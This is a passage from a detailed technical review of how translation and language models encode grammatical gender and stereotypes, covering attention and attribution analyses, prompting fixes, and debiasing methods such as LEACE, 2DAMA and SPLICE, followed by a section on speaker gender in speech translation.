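When a model gets a pair right, the pronoun must have influenced the output, and Manna and colleagues used attention weights to investigate how. Each layer of a Transformer runs attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. For the three models in the 2025 study, they measured how much weight each encoder head put on the pronoun when processing the occupation word. The test sentences average about 13 words, so a head that weighted all words equally would give the pronoun a weight of about 0.08.

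OPUS-MT had one head well above that level, in its second layer. NLLB-200 and mBART each had at least two, in later layers. These two models also had higher pair accuracy, so Manna and colleagues suggest that spreading the task over several heads may work better. But the three models differ in size, training data and the number of languages they translate, and any of these differences could explain the gap in accuracy.

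In OPUS-MT and mBART, a few heads attended strongly to "she", while attention to "he" was weaker and more spread out. This fits a masculine default, because a model that already favours "il bibliotecario" can rely less on the pronoun when it is "he". But the study measured attention only in correct pairs, and most of those involved occupations like "librarian", for which "she" is also the stereotypical pronoun, so the heads may have responded to the match between the pronoun and the occupation.

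In the language models, two heads in layer 15 of 32 gave the most weight to feminine pronouns while the model generated the Italian article and noun:

| Model | Head 10 | Head 25 | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 0.17 | 0.16 | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 0.19 | 0.16 | 36.7% |

The rise in attention from Llama 2 to TowerBase brought no improvement. Attention barely changed from TowerBase to TowerInstruct, but pair accuracy tripled. Manna and colleagues infer that instruction training taught the model to use a signal it already had. A weaker masculine default would explain the numbers equally well.

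### Pronouns in wrong translations, and a repair

Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Pronouns*, compared correct and wrong translations of WinoMT into Spanish and German. The translations came from Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) and mT0 (13 billion), two encoder–decoder models trained to follow written instructions. The researchers used integrated gradients to estimate how much each source word contributed to the translated occupation word. This method changes the input in small steps from an empty baseline to the real sentence and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word.

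The models made many more errors about women than about men. In Spanish, mT0 used the correct gender for 94 percent of men in jobs typical of men, but for only 37 percent of women in jobs typical of women and 12 percent of women in jobs typical of men.

Attanasio and colleagues report that the pronoun contributed about 14 percent less when the models mistranslated a woman than when they translated her correctly. They found no consistent difference for men. The table's caption defines the sign of the difference the other way round, which would mean that the pronoun contributed more to the wrong translations, but the rest of the paper supports the first interpretation, so the caption is probably mistaken.

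A large contribution from the pronoun also doesn't guarantee a correct translation. When mT0 translated into German, the pronoun contributed most for women in jobs typical of women, but only 39 percent of those translations were correct. It contributed least for men in jobs typical of men, where 92 percent were correct. A model with a masculine default can translate these cases correctly without using the pronoun.

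The researchers used the scores to design a fix for Flan-T5. They chose four sentences from those in which the pronoun had contributed least: one about a woman and one about a man in jobs typical of their gender, and one about each in untypical jobs. They translated the four by hand and placed them before every new translation request. For comparison, they did the same with four sentences chosen at random from the same four groups.

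| Examples in the request | Spanish accuracy | ΔG | ΔS | German accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 7.2 | 35.1 | 67.5 | 2.3 | −1.2 |
| Four random | 68.9 | 4.1 | 22.2 | 67.4 | 5.5 | 24.4 |
| Four with low pronoun scores | 72.2 | 2.1 | 19.6 | 69.8 | 2.3 | −10.4 |

In Spanish, accuracy rose by 7.1 points, but random examples alone raised it by 3.8. In German, it rose by only 2.3 points, and the model became noticeably better at anti-stereotypical sentences than at pro-stereotypical ones. The true benefit may be smaller, because the examples came from WinoMT itself. The researchers also tried three ways of translating the second person in each example and reported the best one for each language. The improvement varied by occupation too, with the gap between men and women narrowing for "appraiser" but widening for "farmer".

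Still, four examples were enough to correct some persistent mistranslations. In "The mechanic fixed the problem for the editor and she charged a thousand dollars", Flan-T5 switched from "el mecánico" to "la mecánica". The examples didn't alter the model's weights, so the trained model could already use "she" to choose the mechanic's gender. This supports treating encoded gender as useful information, since the examples made the translations less stereotyped without removing gender from the model.

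Rewording the prompt can have a similar effect. In *The power of Prompts*, Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024) found a prompt that raised the WinoMT accuracy of Llama 2's chat version by 12.4 points in Catalan and 11.7 in Spanish, compared with simpler prompts.

### When the encoded gender is the stereotype

The Dutch experiment by Klein and colleagues also included sentences about men, such as "De man is een loodgieter" ("The man is a plumber"), so it shows how swapping the subject's gender affects a model's vectors. Across all sentences, the occupation word's vector fell on the side matching the subject's gender 82.5 percent of the time when the subject fitted the stereotype and 43.7 percent when the subject contradicted it. The stereotypes came from Dutch employment statistics.

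| Subject and form of the noun | Job typical of the subject's gender | Job untypical of the subject's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Man, no feminine ending | 93% | 40% |
| Woman, no feminine ending | 60% | 9% |
| Woman, feminine ending | 97% | 83% |

The first two rows can be read as minimal pairs. For male-typed jobs, the vector was on the correct side for 93 percent of men and 9 percent of women, a total of 102 percent. For female-typed jobs, it was on the correct side for 40 percent of men and 60 percent of women, a total of 100 percent. If changing the subject never moved a vector to the other side, each total would be 100 percent. So the subject almost never determined the side, unless it moved nearly as many vectors in the wrong direction as in the right one.

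For nouns without a feminine ending, the gender that can be read from the vector is mostly the occupation's stereotype. The harmful-bias interpretation fits this result much better than it fits the Barcelona experiment with translation encoders, where the balanced test set ruled out stereotypes as the main explanation. Both experiments detected gender in the occupation word, but it came largely from the sentence in the Barcelona experiment and largely from the training text in this one.

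Some of the Dutch result may be due to the language and the method. Dutch speakers, especially in the Netherlands, often use forms like "loodgieter" for women too, so the word is not an error in these sentences. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the gender direction may mix grammatical endings with social associations. Their formula for deciding which side of the gender boundary a vector falls on also leaves out the constant that the trained classifier adds, which could shift the boundary towards either gender. Such a shift would change the individual percentages but would not make the vectors respond less to the subject.

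BERT also isn't a translation model. This BERT was trained on only about 26 million words, and nothing in its training required the vector of "loodgieter" to help a decoder choose between "il" and "la".

### Newer and larger models

The translation results above come from 2020 to 2024 models that are small by current standards. They show how a translation model can fail, but their error rates should not be applied to the best systems of late 2026.

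Some newer results are better. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) tested speech translation systems with fewer than 32 billion parameters on a spoken version of WinoMT. Systems that used Tower+, a later model in the Tower family, had gender and stereotype gaps close to zero, while others relied more on associations from training. Small gaps rule out a strong masculine default on these sentences, but they don't by themselves prove high accuracy.

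*Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) used German source sentences, where the occupation noun itself can show the person's gender. GPT-4o-mini did better than conventional translation systems, but most of the models were still biased. Difficulty linking a pronoun to the right person can't explain all of their errors, because a model doesn't need the pronoun when the noun shows the gender.

In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (June 2026), Merx, Vylomova and Cohn tested Gemma 3, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, on the MT-GenEval test set. The model translated English sentences that state a person's gender. The eight target languages included Arabic, German, Hindi and Italian. The official score counts a translation as correct if it contains no word of the wrong gender, so even an empty translation would pass. They therefore added a strict score that also requires a word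 of the correct gender.

| Source sentence states the gender | Strict accuracy | Official accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain translation request | 59.2% | 72.8% |
| Request also states the person's gender | 65.2% | 79.3% |

The true accuracy is probably higher than the figure in either row, because both scores can count a harmless difference as a gender error, such as "le 17 mars" in a French translation where the reference has "du 17 mars". The comparison between the rows is more reliable. The request only repeated what the sentence already stated, yet it raised strict accuracy by 6 points, so Gemma 3 had not made full use of the cue in the sentence.

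In another part of the test, the cue was in the preceding sentence. Strict accuracy was 47.0 percent when the model was given only the sentence to be translated, 67.5 percent when it was also given the context, and 72.9 percent when the gender was stated directly in the request.

Larger commercial models still have a masculine default. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, found that models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred masculine forms when translating from Basque, which has no gendered pronouns. The Basque sentences contain no gender cue, so they don't show how well these models follow a "she". Large models can follow unfamiliar pronouns closely, at least in English. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were more than 95 percent accurate on nearly all the neopronouns (newly coined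 pronouns such as "xe") it tested, but that task doesn't require the models to choose between "il meccanico" and "la meccanica".

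## Removing stereotypes while keeping factual gender

Researchers have altered word vectors, contextual vectors and model weights to test whether erasing gender information makes a model fairer without causing new errors, as it should if that information is simply a bias. The results depend heavily on whether they erased all gender information or only the part that follows stereotypes.

### Corrected word vectors in a translation system

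Escudé Font and Costa-jussà (2019), in *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques*, ran the first such test in translation. They trained ten English–Spanish Transformers on 16.6 million sentence pairs. One system learned its word vectors from scratch, and the other nine started from ready-made vectors in the encoder, the decoder or both. The ready-made vectors came in three versions:

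- ordinary GloVe, a widely used word embedding
- GloVe after the correction by Bolukbasi and colleagues
- GN-GloVe, which keeps gender in a separate coordinate

In the test sentence "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk", "friend" has to become "amiga". Other versions replace "her" with "him", "Mary" or "John". With "him" and "John", all ten systems correctly chose "amigo" at least 99.9 percent of the time. Results for "her" and "Mary" varied much more. The table shows how often each system wrote "amiga", along with its BLEU score on ordinary news text.

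| Starting vectors | Used in | "amiga" after "her" | "amiga" after "Mary" | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 69.5% | 29.78 |
| GloVe | Encoder | 2.6% | 0.0% | 30.21 |
| GloVe | Decoder | 95.0% | 4.0% | 30.24 |
| GloVe | Both | 100.0% | 90.0% | 30.62 |
| Corrected GloVe | Encoder | 100.0% | 99.5% | 30.16 |
| Corrected GloVe | Decoder | 12.0% | 0.0% | 30.09 |
| Corrected GloVe | Both | 99.9% | 100.0% | 29.95 |
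| GN-GloVe | Encoder | 100.0% | 7.7% | 29.12 |
| GN-GloVe | Decoder | 97.2% | 51.8% | 30.13 |
| GN-GloVe | Both | 99.6% | 56.4% | 30.74 |

The system trained from scratch was already right 99.8 percent of the time after "her", so debiasing could hardly improve that result. After "Mary", accuracy rose from 69.5 to 100 percent with debiased vectors on both sides. Ordinary GloVe vectors reached 90 percent without debiasing, so they account for about two thirds of that rise.

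This gain is compatible with the argument that translation needs encoded gender. The correction removes gender from words like "clerk" but leaves it in words like "she", and a system scores higher on the test when it uses the gender of "her" or "Mary" to translate "friend". In the log-odds model, the correction should shrink the occupation's prior without weakening the cue, so that even a weak cue can determine the output.

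The evidence for this gain is thin. With corrected vectors in the decoder only, the system wrote "amiga" after "her" 12 percent of the time, and with ordinary GloVe vectors in the encoder only, it did so 2.6 percent of the time. These differences are far larger than the 10-point gap between corrected and ordinary vectors in both the encoder and decoder, and the paper gives a single result for each set-up. Training continued to update the vectors, so stereotypes could have returned. The test also scores only the word "friend". When the friend was a refrigeration mechanic, nine of the ten systems wrote the masculine "mecánico", most of them just after writing "mi amiga".

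### Is gender that is easier to extract more harmful?

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, compared the gender information in a model's vectors with the bias in its behaviour. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on two English tasks, using the original training data and versions altered to reduce bias. They measured how easily a probe could learn gender from the vectors. Their score, compression, is higher when the probe needs fewer examples to predict gender well.

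In the first task, the model had to link pronouns to the people they referred to. Compression explained 82 percent of the variation in the gap between pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. In the second task, the model had to predict people's occupations from their biographies. Here compression explained at most 35 percent of the variation in any of nine measures of bias, and less than 10 percent in five of them.

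The probes' labels may explain the difference. For the pronoun task, Orgad and colleagues hid the pronouns and labeled each occupation with its stereotypical gender. For the biographies, they used the person's actual gender as the label. Extractable gender therefore correlated strongly with biased behaviour when the probe measured stereotypes, but only weakly when it measured actual gender. However, the tasks also differ in other ways, and the strong correlation comes from only four versions of the training data, two with low bias and two with high bias.

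The biography experiments also show that a model can become less biased without losing the gender information in its vectors. Orgad and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had as many women as men. They measured bias as the correlation, across occupations, between the share of women and the model's accuracy gap between women and men. Balancing the data reduced this correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 but lowered compression only from 4.12 to 3.57. When they froze the language model and retrained its final layer on the original data, the correlation rose back to 0.70. Deleting names and gendered words from the biographies instead lowered compression to 1.70 but reduced the correlation only to 0.70, and retraining then barely changed it.

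Orgad and colleagues conclude that the less biased of two models is probably the one with lower compression. That is reasonable for a program that predicts occupations, because the task doesn't require a person's gender. But a translation model might have low compression because it has lost the gender given by a pronoun, information that correct translation can require.

### Filtering out the stereotype

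Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, tried to remove stereotypes from contextual vectors without removing factual gender. They worked with two versions of BERT and a smaller model called ELECTRA, all of which predict hidden words in English. Their example sentence is "[noun] examined the farmer for injuries because [pronoun] was caring", with either word hidden or shown. The method has four steps:

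1. Measure each occupation's stereotype. The score is the logarithm of P("he")/P("she") when the noun is shown, minus the same logarithm when it is hidden. The average was −1.84 for "nurse" and 0.87 for "carpenter".
2. Record how the hidden pronoun's vector changes when the noun is shown, and how the hidden noun's vector changes when the pronoun is shown.
3. Train a probe that rotates both kinds of change into the same new coordinates and gives each coordinate two weights. One set of weights has to reproduce the stereotype scores, and the other has to reproduce the pronoun's gender.
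4. Remove the coordinates that have a stereotype weight, and rotate the vectors back.

A second version of the filter keeps a coordinate if its weight for factual gender is larger than its weight for stereotype. The models had 256 to 1,024 coordinates, and the stereotype occupied between 18 and 80 of them.

The table compares the two filters, applied to the top four layers of BERT large and the top two of the other models. The "neutral" and "gendered" columns give the average squared score from step 1 for 104 neutral nouns, such as "nurse", and 26 gendered ones, such as "queen". A good filter brings the neutral score close to zero and leaves the gendered score high. The last two columns show how often the model predicted a hidden pronoun correctly in a separate set of 8,908 paragraphs, where a name usually made the person's gender clear.

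| Model | Filter | Neutral nouns | Gendered nouns | Masculine pronouns correct | Feminine pronouns correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | None | 0.099 | 1.363 | 81.6% | 78.1% |
| BERT large | Remove all stereotype coordinates | 0.033 | 0.061 | 77.0% | 72.4% |
| BERT large | Keep factual gender | 0.010 | 0.292 | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| BERT base | None | 0.504 | 6.177 | 75.2% | 71.2% |
| BERT base | Remove all stereotype coordinates | 0.102 | 2.213 | 70.6% | 48.7% |
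| BERT base | Keep factual gender | 0.145 | 2.965 | 69.0% | 54.9% |
| ELECTRA | None | 0.367 | 1.360 | 68.0% | 62.4% |
| ELECTRA | Remove all stereotype coordinates | 0.073 | 0.048 | 72.1% | 24.9% |
| ELECTRA | Keep factual gender | 0.101 | 0.488 | 72.1% | 66.1% |

ELECTRA provides the clearest evidence that removing stereotypes can hurt women. Removing every stereotype coordinate reduced its accuracy on feminine pronouns from 62.4 to 24.9 percent, while accuracy on masculine pronouns rose. With less gender information, the model defaulted to the masculine. Keeping the mainly factual coordinates raised accuracy on feminine pronouns to 66.1 percent, slightly above the original. Limisiewicz and Mareček suggest that stereotypes had interfered with predicting the correct pronoun.

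The gentler filter was less successful in BERT base, where accuracy on feminine pronouns stayed 16 points below the original. It also removed much of the factual gender it was meant to protect. The average squared score for gendered nouns fell by 52 percent in BERT base, 64 percent in ELECTRA and 79 percent in BERT large.

Limisiewicz and Mareček also warn that a model with this filter still contains information about people's factual gender. A program that screens CVs could learn to rely on that information. The filter therefore suits tasks that need gender, such as translation, better than tasks that should ignore it.

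### Erasing a concept with LEACE

The 2022 filter is not guaranteed to find every coordinate that contains stereotype information. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced a concept-erasure method that does offer a guarantee, though only against linear classifiers. They proved that a linear classifier trained with a standard loss function can do no better than always giving the same answer if and only if every class has the same average vector. For gender, this means that the masculine and feminine examples must have the same average vector. Equivalently, no coordinate can have any covariance with the gender label.

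Many alterations would satisfy this condition, including replacing every vector with zeros. LEACE is the linear alteration that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. For a vector x from a set X with gender labels Z, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

It works as follows:

1. Subtract the average vector, E[X].
2. Multiply by W, which rescales the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and vary equally. This is called whitening.
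3. Apply P, which keeps only the part of the vector in the directions that covary with Z.
4. Multiply by W⁺ to undo the whitening.
5. Subtract the result from the original vector.

If the vectors are already white and Z has two values, the method removes only the component along the line between the two class averages.

A nonlinear network may still detect information that LEACE hides from a linear classifier. Suppose one coordinate is always −1 or 1 for women and −2 or 2 for men, with the two signs equally common. Both groups average zero, but gender can be determined perfectly from the coordinate's absolute value.

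*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE and similar methods equalise the averages for men and women over the whole dataset but not within each category of the task. In an invented example, a coordinate is 1 for female nurses and male mechanics, and −1 for male nurses and female mechanics. If the four groups are equally large, men and women have the same overall average, but anyone who knows the occupation can still read the gender from the coordinate.

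### Two signals in 2DAMA

In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz and colleagues built LEACE into a method called 2DAMA. 2DAMA changes a model's weights permanently, so the model needs no extra filter when it runs. The changes apply to the feed-forward parts of roughly a third of the layers, above the middle of the network. A feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately.

For translation into German, the procedure is roughly this:

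1. Give the model unfinished translations that contain stereotyped but neutral occupations, such as "English: The salesperson is not working today. German:". The model has to continue with "Der" or "Die". There are 219 occupations and 11 sentence patterns, which makes 2,409 prompts.
2. For each edited layer, record the input vector and work out which output vector would make the gendered word most likely. These pairs define the stereotype signal.
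3. Repeat this with 26 words whose meaning fixes the gender, such as "king" and "queen". These define the factual signal.
4. Whiten the vectors and find the directions that covary with either signal.
5. Decide for each direction whether to erase or keep it.
6. Multiply the layer's old weights by I − W⁺P̃W, where I leaves a vector unchanged and P̃ covers only the directions to be erased.

Step 5 would be unnecessary if the stereotype and factual gender signals were at right angles to each other. The proof mentioned earlier, that erasing one signal can leave the other intact, also requires this. In the simplest case, each signal lies along a single direction in whitened vectors, with an angle θ between them. Erasing the stereotype then leaves a fraction sin θ of the factual signal, which is all of it at 90 degrees, 71 percent at 45 degrees, and half at 30 degrees.

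Limisiewicz and colleagues' proof also assumes that whitening preserves right angles, which it generally doesn't. The signals therefore have to be at right angles to each other after whitening, as *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) makes explicit for LEACE.

Real models are unlikely to meet this condition. The meaning of "queen" and a stereotype about nurses both make "Die" more likely, so they must affect the same output somewhere in the network. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that models also learn a correlation between factual and stereotypical cues from their training text, where the line between the two is often vague.

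2DAMA therefore uses a threshold, t, to choose which directions to keep. The paper describes the rule in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, the method erases directions whose correlation is t times higher with the factual signal than with the stereotype, but in a figure caption, it keeps a direction if the stereotype's covariance is below the threshold.

The results fit the rule in the caption. With t = 0.05, the method kept only 12 to 22 directions per layer, which contained about 1 percent of the stereotype signal but at least 30 percent of the factual signal. The rule in the text would have erased the most factual directions first. Limisiewicz and colleagues also report that a higher t preserves more factual gender. The method most plausibly keeps a direction if its stereotype covariance is less than t times its factual covariance. If t instead limited the stereotype's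 share of the total, t = 1 would keep almost everything, but the model's behaviour still changed considerably at that setting.

### German and Czech translations

Limisiewicz and colleagues applied the method to ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained for translation. The table shows the model's gender gaps on WinoMT and its translation quality on ordinary text, measured by COMET and chrF. COMET scores come from a neural network trained to imitate human ratings, and chrF measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one.

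| Target | Version | ΔS | ΔG | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 86.7 | 58.1 |
| German | Erasure alone | 20.5 | 10.0 | 85.3 | 55.4 |
| German | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 85.1 | 54.8 |
| German | 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 85.4 | 55.4 |
| Czech | Original | 26.3 | 2.1 | 89.7 | 53.8 |
| Czech | Erasure alone | 21.6 | 17.7 | 88.6 | 50.1 |
| Czech | 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 88.5 | 49.9 |
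| Czech | 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 88.8 | 50.4 |

Erasure alone reduced the stereotype gap in both languages but increased the gap between men and women (ΔG), from 3.7 to 10.0 in German and from 2.1 to 17.7 in Czech. The French experiments had suggested that erasure would cause this kind of damage.

An invented example in the log-odds model shows how this can happen. The system has a general masculine default of −1.5. "Mechanic" lowers the score by another 1.5 and "receptionist" raises it by 1.5, while "she" adds 2.5 and "he" subtracts 2.5. One kind of erasure removes the stereotypes and 60 percent of the pronoun's effect, while the other removes only the stereotypes.

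| Sentence | Original | Stereotype and 60% of cue removed | Only stereotype removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic, "he" | −5.5 (correct) | −2.5 (correct) | −4.0 (correct) |
| Mechanic, "she" | −0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) | 1.0 (correct) |
| Receptionist, "he" | −2.5 (correct) | −2.5 (correct) | −4.0 (correct) |
| Receptionist, "she" | 2.5 (correct) | −0.5 (wrong) | 1.0 (correct) |

Both kinds of erasure eliminate the stereotype gap, but the first does so by making the system get every woman's gender wrong, and only the second makes it translate everyone's gender correctly.

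The German result with t = 0.05 is closest to the second kind. ΔS fell to 22.6 and ΔG stayed about the same, at 3.3. The true ΔS may be lower, because another table in the paper gives 14.4 for what appears to be the same model. On BUG, a test set of naturally occurring sentences, both German gaps shrank, ΔS from 7.8 to 4.4 and ΔG from 32.5 to 27.8.

In Czech, keeping factual gender reduced the gap between men and women (ΔG) only slightly, from 17.7 with erasure alone to 14.6. The original model's gap was 2.1. Limisiewicz and colleagues recommend a higher threshold for this problem, and t = 1 did reduce the Czech gap to 7.2. But in German it produced a gap of −10.1, so the model did worse on men by as much as it had done worse on women after erasure alone.

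Limisiewicz and colleagues also tested the edited models on Russian, although none of the editing prompts were in Russian. After editing with the English, German and Czech prompts together, ΔS in Russian fell from 10.2 to 1.3, which could mean that the languages share a stereotype signal. However, ΔG rose from 25.7 to 33.4, so a stronger masculine default may have hidden the stereotypes, as it may have in the Barcelona study's shared system. The paper reports both gaps but not overall accuracy, so it's hard to tell these explanations apart or to know how many more references to women any version translated correctly.

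Translations from English also got worse. With t = 0.05, the model lost 3.3 chrF points in German and 3.9 in Czech, and between 1.2 and 1.6 COMET points. Translation into English hardly changed, losing at most 0.2 COMET points and 0.5 chrF points. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that part of the loss may come from reference texts that mention more men than women, which would favour a biased model. The edit may also have damaged the model's use of articles, because it weakens signals that lead to "der" and "die", which also mark the gender of German words for objects, such as "der Tisch" (the table).

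### How separable the two signals are

Limisiewicz and colleagues measured how much of the stereotype and factual gender signals the method erased from 12 layers of Llama 2 13B, using English prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because". With t = 0.05, the method removed 98.9 to 99.6 percent of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 54.0 to 69.4 percent of the covariance with factual gender, which it was designed to preserve.

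Factual gender and stereotype are partly separable. In the first edited layer, 12 directions held 31 percent of the factual signal and only 0.4 percent of the stereotype. The other 69 percent of the factual signal lay in 712 directions that it shared with the stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that factual gender is concentrated in a few directions, while the stereotype is spread thinly over many. A method can keep the few strongly factual directions and retain little of the stereotype, but in the other directions it has to remove some factual gender or leave some of the stereotype.

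These percentages describe covariance inside the edited layers, so they don't show how much the model relied on either signal. To measure that, Limisiewicz and colleagues took occupations that weren't in the editing prompts and calculated y = P("he") − P("she") for each. They then fitted

y = aₛxₛ + a_f x_f + b

where xₛ and x_f are human ratings of how strongly a word is associated with men or women through stereotype and through its meaning. The coefficients aₛ and a_f show how much each kind of association affects the model's choice of pronoun.

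| Model | Version | Stereotype, aₛ | Factual gender, a_f | a_f / aₛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 0.234 | 0.311 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Erasure alone | 0.118 | 0.171 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | Original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Erasure alone | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 0.262 | 0.333 | 1.3 |
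| Llama 3 8B | Erasure alone | 0.084 | 0.157 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 1.5 |

Erasing about 99 percent of the stereotype's covariance in Llama 2 13B only halved the stereotype's influence on the pronoun. The remaining influence may come from layers the method did not change or from nonlinear information. In all three models, 2DAMA preserved more of the influence of factual gender than erasure alone did, but it also preserved more of the stereotype's influence. The ratio between the two improved slightly in the two Llama 2 models and worsened in Llama 3.

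The choice of factual words may also limit the method in translation. All 26 are nouns that are gendered by definition, like "king" and "chairwoman", while WinoMT relies on pronouns. The directions that separate "king" from "queen" may not be the ones that connect "she" to "mechanic", so 2DAMA could erase part of the cue WinoMT depends on. Limisiewicz and Mareček used pronouns to define factual gender in 2022, but they didn't test translation.

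Holstege and colleagues developed SPLICE, a method that removes one signal and exactly preserves the covariance with another, even if the two aren't at right angles. They say it could be used to remove gender bias while preserving grammatical gender. SPLICE only requires that the two sets of directions have no direction in common. In the single-direction example with an angle of 30 degrees, LEACE would leave half of the factual signal and SPLICE would leave all of it. But at that angle SPLICE can stretch some whitened vectors to twice their length, and the distortion grows as the angle shrinks.

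Holstege and colleagues also proved that this advantage disappears after training a new linear classifier on the altered vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because the classifier makes the same predictions after LEACE as after SPLICE. Some of the factual gender that LEACE seems to destroy must therefore remain in a form that the unchanged model can't use. Retraining the later layers of a translation model after erasure might recover some of it, although the proof covers only linear classifiers. Orgad and colleagues' experiments show that retraining on biased data can also bring back the stereotypes.

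## Speech translation: gender taken from the speaker's voice

Methods like 2DAMA are meant to preserve the gender conveyed by words like "queen" and "she". In "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", no word indicates the speaker's gender, but a French translation needs "je suis né" for a man and "je suis née" for a woman. A text translation system can only guess, but a speech translation system also receives the speaker's voice, which differs on average between men and women. If the system uses the voice, it will choose the correct gender for more women, but it will also be inferring people's gender from how they sound.

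A cascade system transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript. The transcript contains the same words whoever says them, so the translation step can't use the speaker's voice to determine gender. A direct system computes its source representation from the audio, so information about the voice can reach the decoder.

### A test set where the voice is the cue

The standard test for this problem is MuST-SHE, which Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Gender in Danger?*, built from TED talks. It has 1,062 recorded segments with Italian translations and 1,074 with French ones, from 273 speakers, and the team later added Spanish. The segments fall into two categories:

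- In Category 1, speakers talk about themselves and only the audio hints at their gender. There are 560 such segments for Italian and 612 for French.
- In Category 2, they talk about someone else, whose gender is clear from a word such as "she", "mom" or "Paul". In about half of these segments, that person's gender differs from the speaker's.

Every human translation comes with a copy in which the gender-marked words have the opposite gender. For example, "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai", the translation for a female speaker, is paired with "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai". Researchers now usually report two scores. Coverage is the share of these marked words that a system produces in either gender, and gender accuracy is the share of those produced words that have the correct gender.

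The gender labels follow the speakers' self-identification in public profiles, according to *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), and don't come from listening to the recordings. In *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) labeled the much larger collection that MuST-SHE comes from, using the pronouns in each speaker's description on the TED website. They treat "she" or "he" as the form a speaker accepts, which may not fully describe the speaker's gender identity. They left out the few speakers described as "they", partly because the human translations used no gender-neutral forms for them.

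Bentivogli and colleagues compared a cascade, a direct system, and a cascade that received a label with the speaker's gender. Their results imply the following gender accuracies for Category 1:

| System | Italian, women | Italian, men | French, women | French, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 32% | 77% | 35% | 79% |
| Direct | 50% | 87% | 46% | 86% |
| Cascade with gender label | 81% | 94% | 88% | 93% |

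If a system's choice of gender were unrelated to the speaker's gender, its accuracies for women and men would add up to about 100 percent. The cascade's totals are 109 and 114 percent, perhaps because men and women say different things in their talks. The direct system's totals are 137 and 132 percent, so it probably used the voice to some extent, although its translations were worse overall.

### How much of the voice reaches the decoder

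Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, used a probe to measure how much information about the speaker's gender three direct systems retain. A speech encoder turns each recording into a sequence of vectors, and the length of the sequence depends on the recording. The probe combines the vectors from the whole sequence using attention, as a decoder does, but it uses the same learned query vector for every recording. A linear classifier then labels the result "she" or "he".

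The attention-based probe finds gender information that simpler probes miss. With one of the encoders, it reached an F1 score of 90, compared with 76 for a probe that averaged all the vectors. A more flexible probe can also memorise more, but Fucci and colleagues tested it on speakers who were not in the training data, so it could not have succeeded by recognising individual voices.

One of the three systems is a conventional encoder–decoder trained on TED talks. The other two, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, connect a speech encoder to a model originally built for text translation. An adapter shortens the sequence of speech vectors and converts them into a form the text model can use. The table gives averages over Spanish, French and Italian for sentences in which speakers describe themselves. Random guessing would give a probe score of about 50.

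| System | Probe before adapter | Probe on final speech vectors | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Overall quality (COMET) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder | – | 94.6 | 78.5% | 92.3% | 74.8 |
| ZeroSwot | 89.6 | 61.4 | 50.7% | 74.9% | 83.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 68.5 | 54.0 | 14.3% | 90.3% | 80.4 |

SeamlessM4T uses masculine forms for nearly everyone. Its accuracies for women and men add up to 105 percent, close to the 100 percent expected if the speaker's gender had no effect on the output. The total is 126 percent for ZeroSwot and 171 percent for the encoder–decoder.

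ZeroSwot's speech encoder retains a lot of gender information, but its adapter discards most of it. Fucci and colleagues leave the cause to future research. One likely reason is that ZeroSwot is trained to produce speech vectors that resemble those of the corresponding text, which contain no information about the voice.

In 2020, Gaido and colleagues trained a direct speech translation system to imitate a text translation model. This improved the system's overall quality but caused a similar problem. After this training, it used the right gender for only 21 percent of the Italian words about female speakers. Further training without the imitation raised this to 34 percent, still far below the 80 percent for male speakers.

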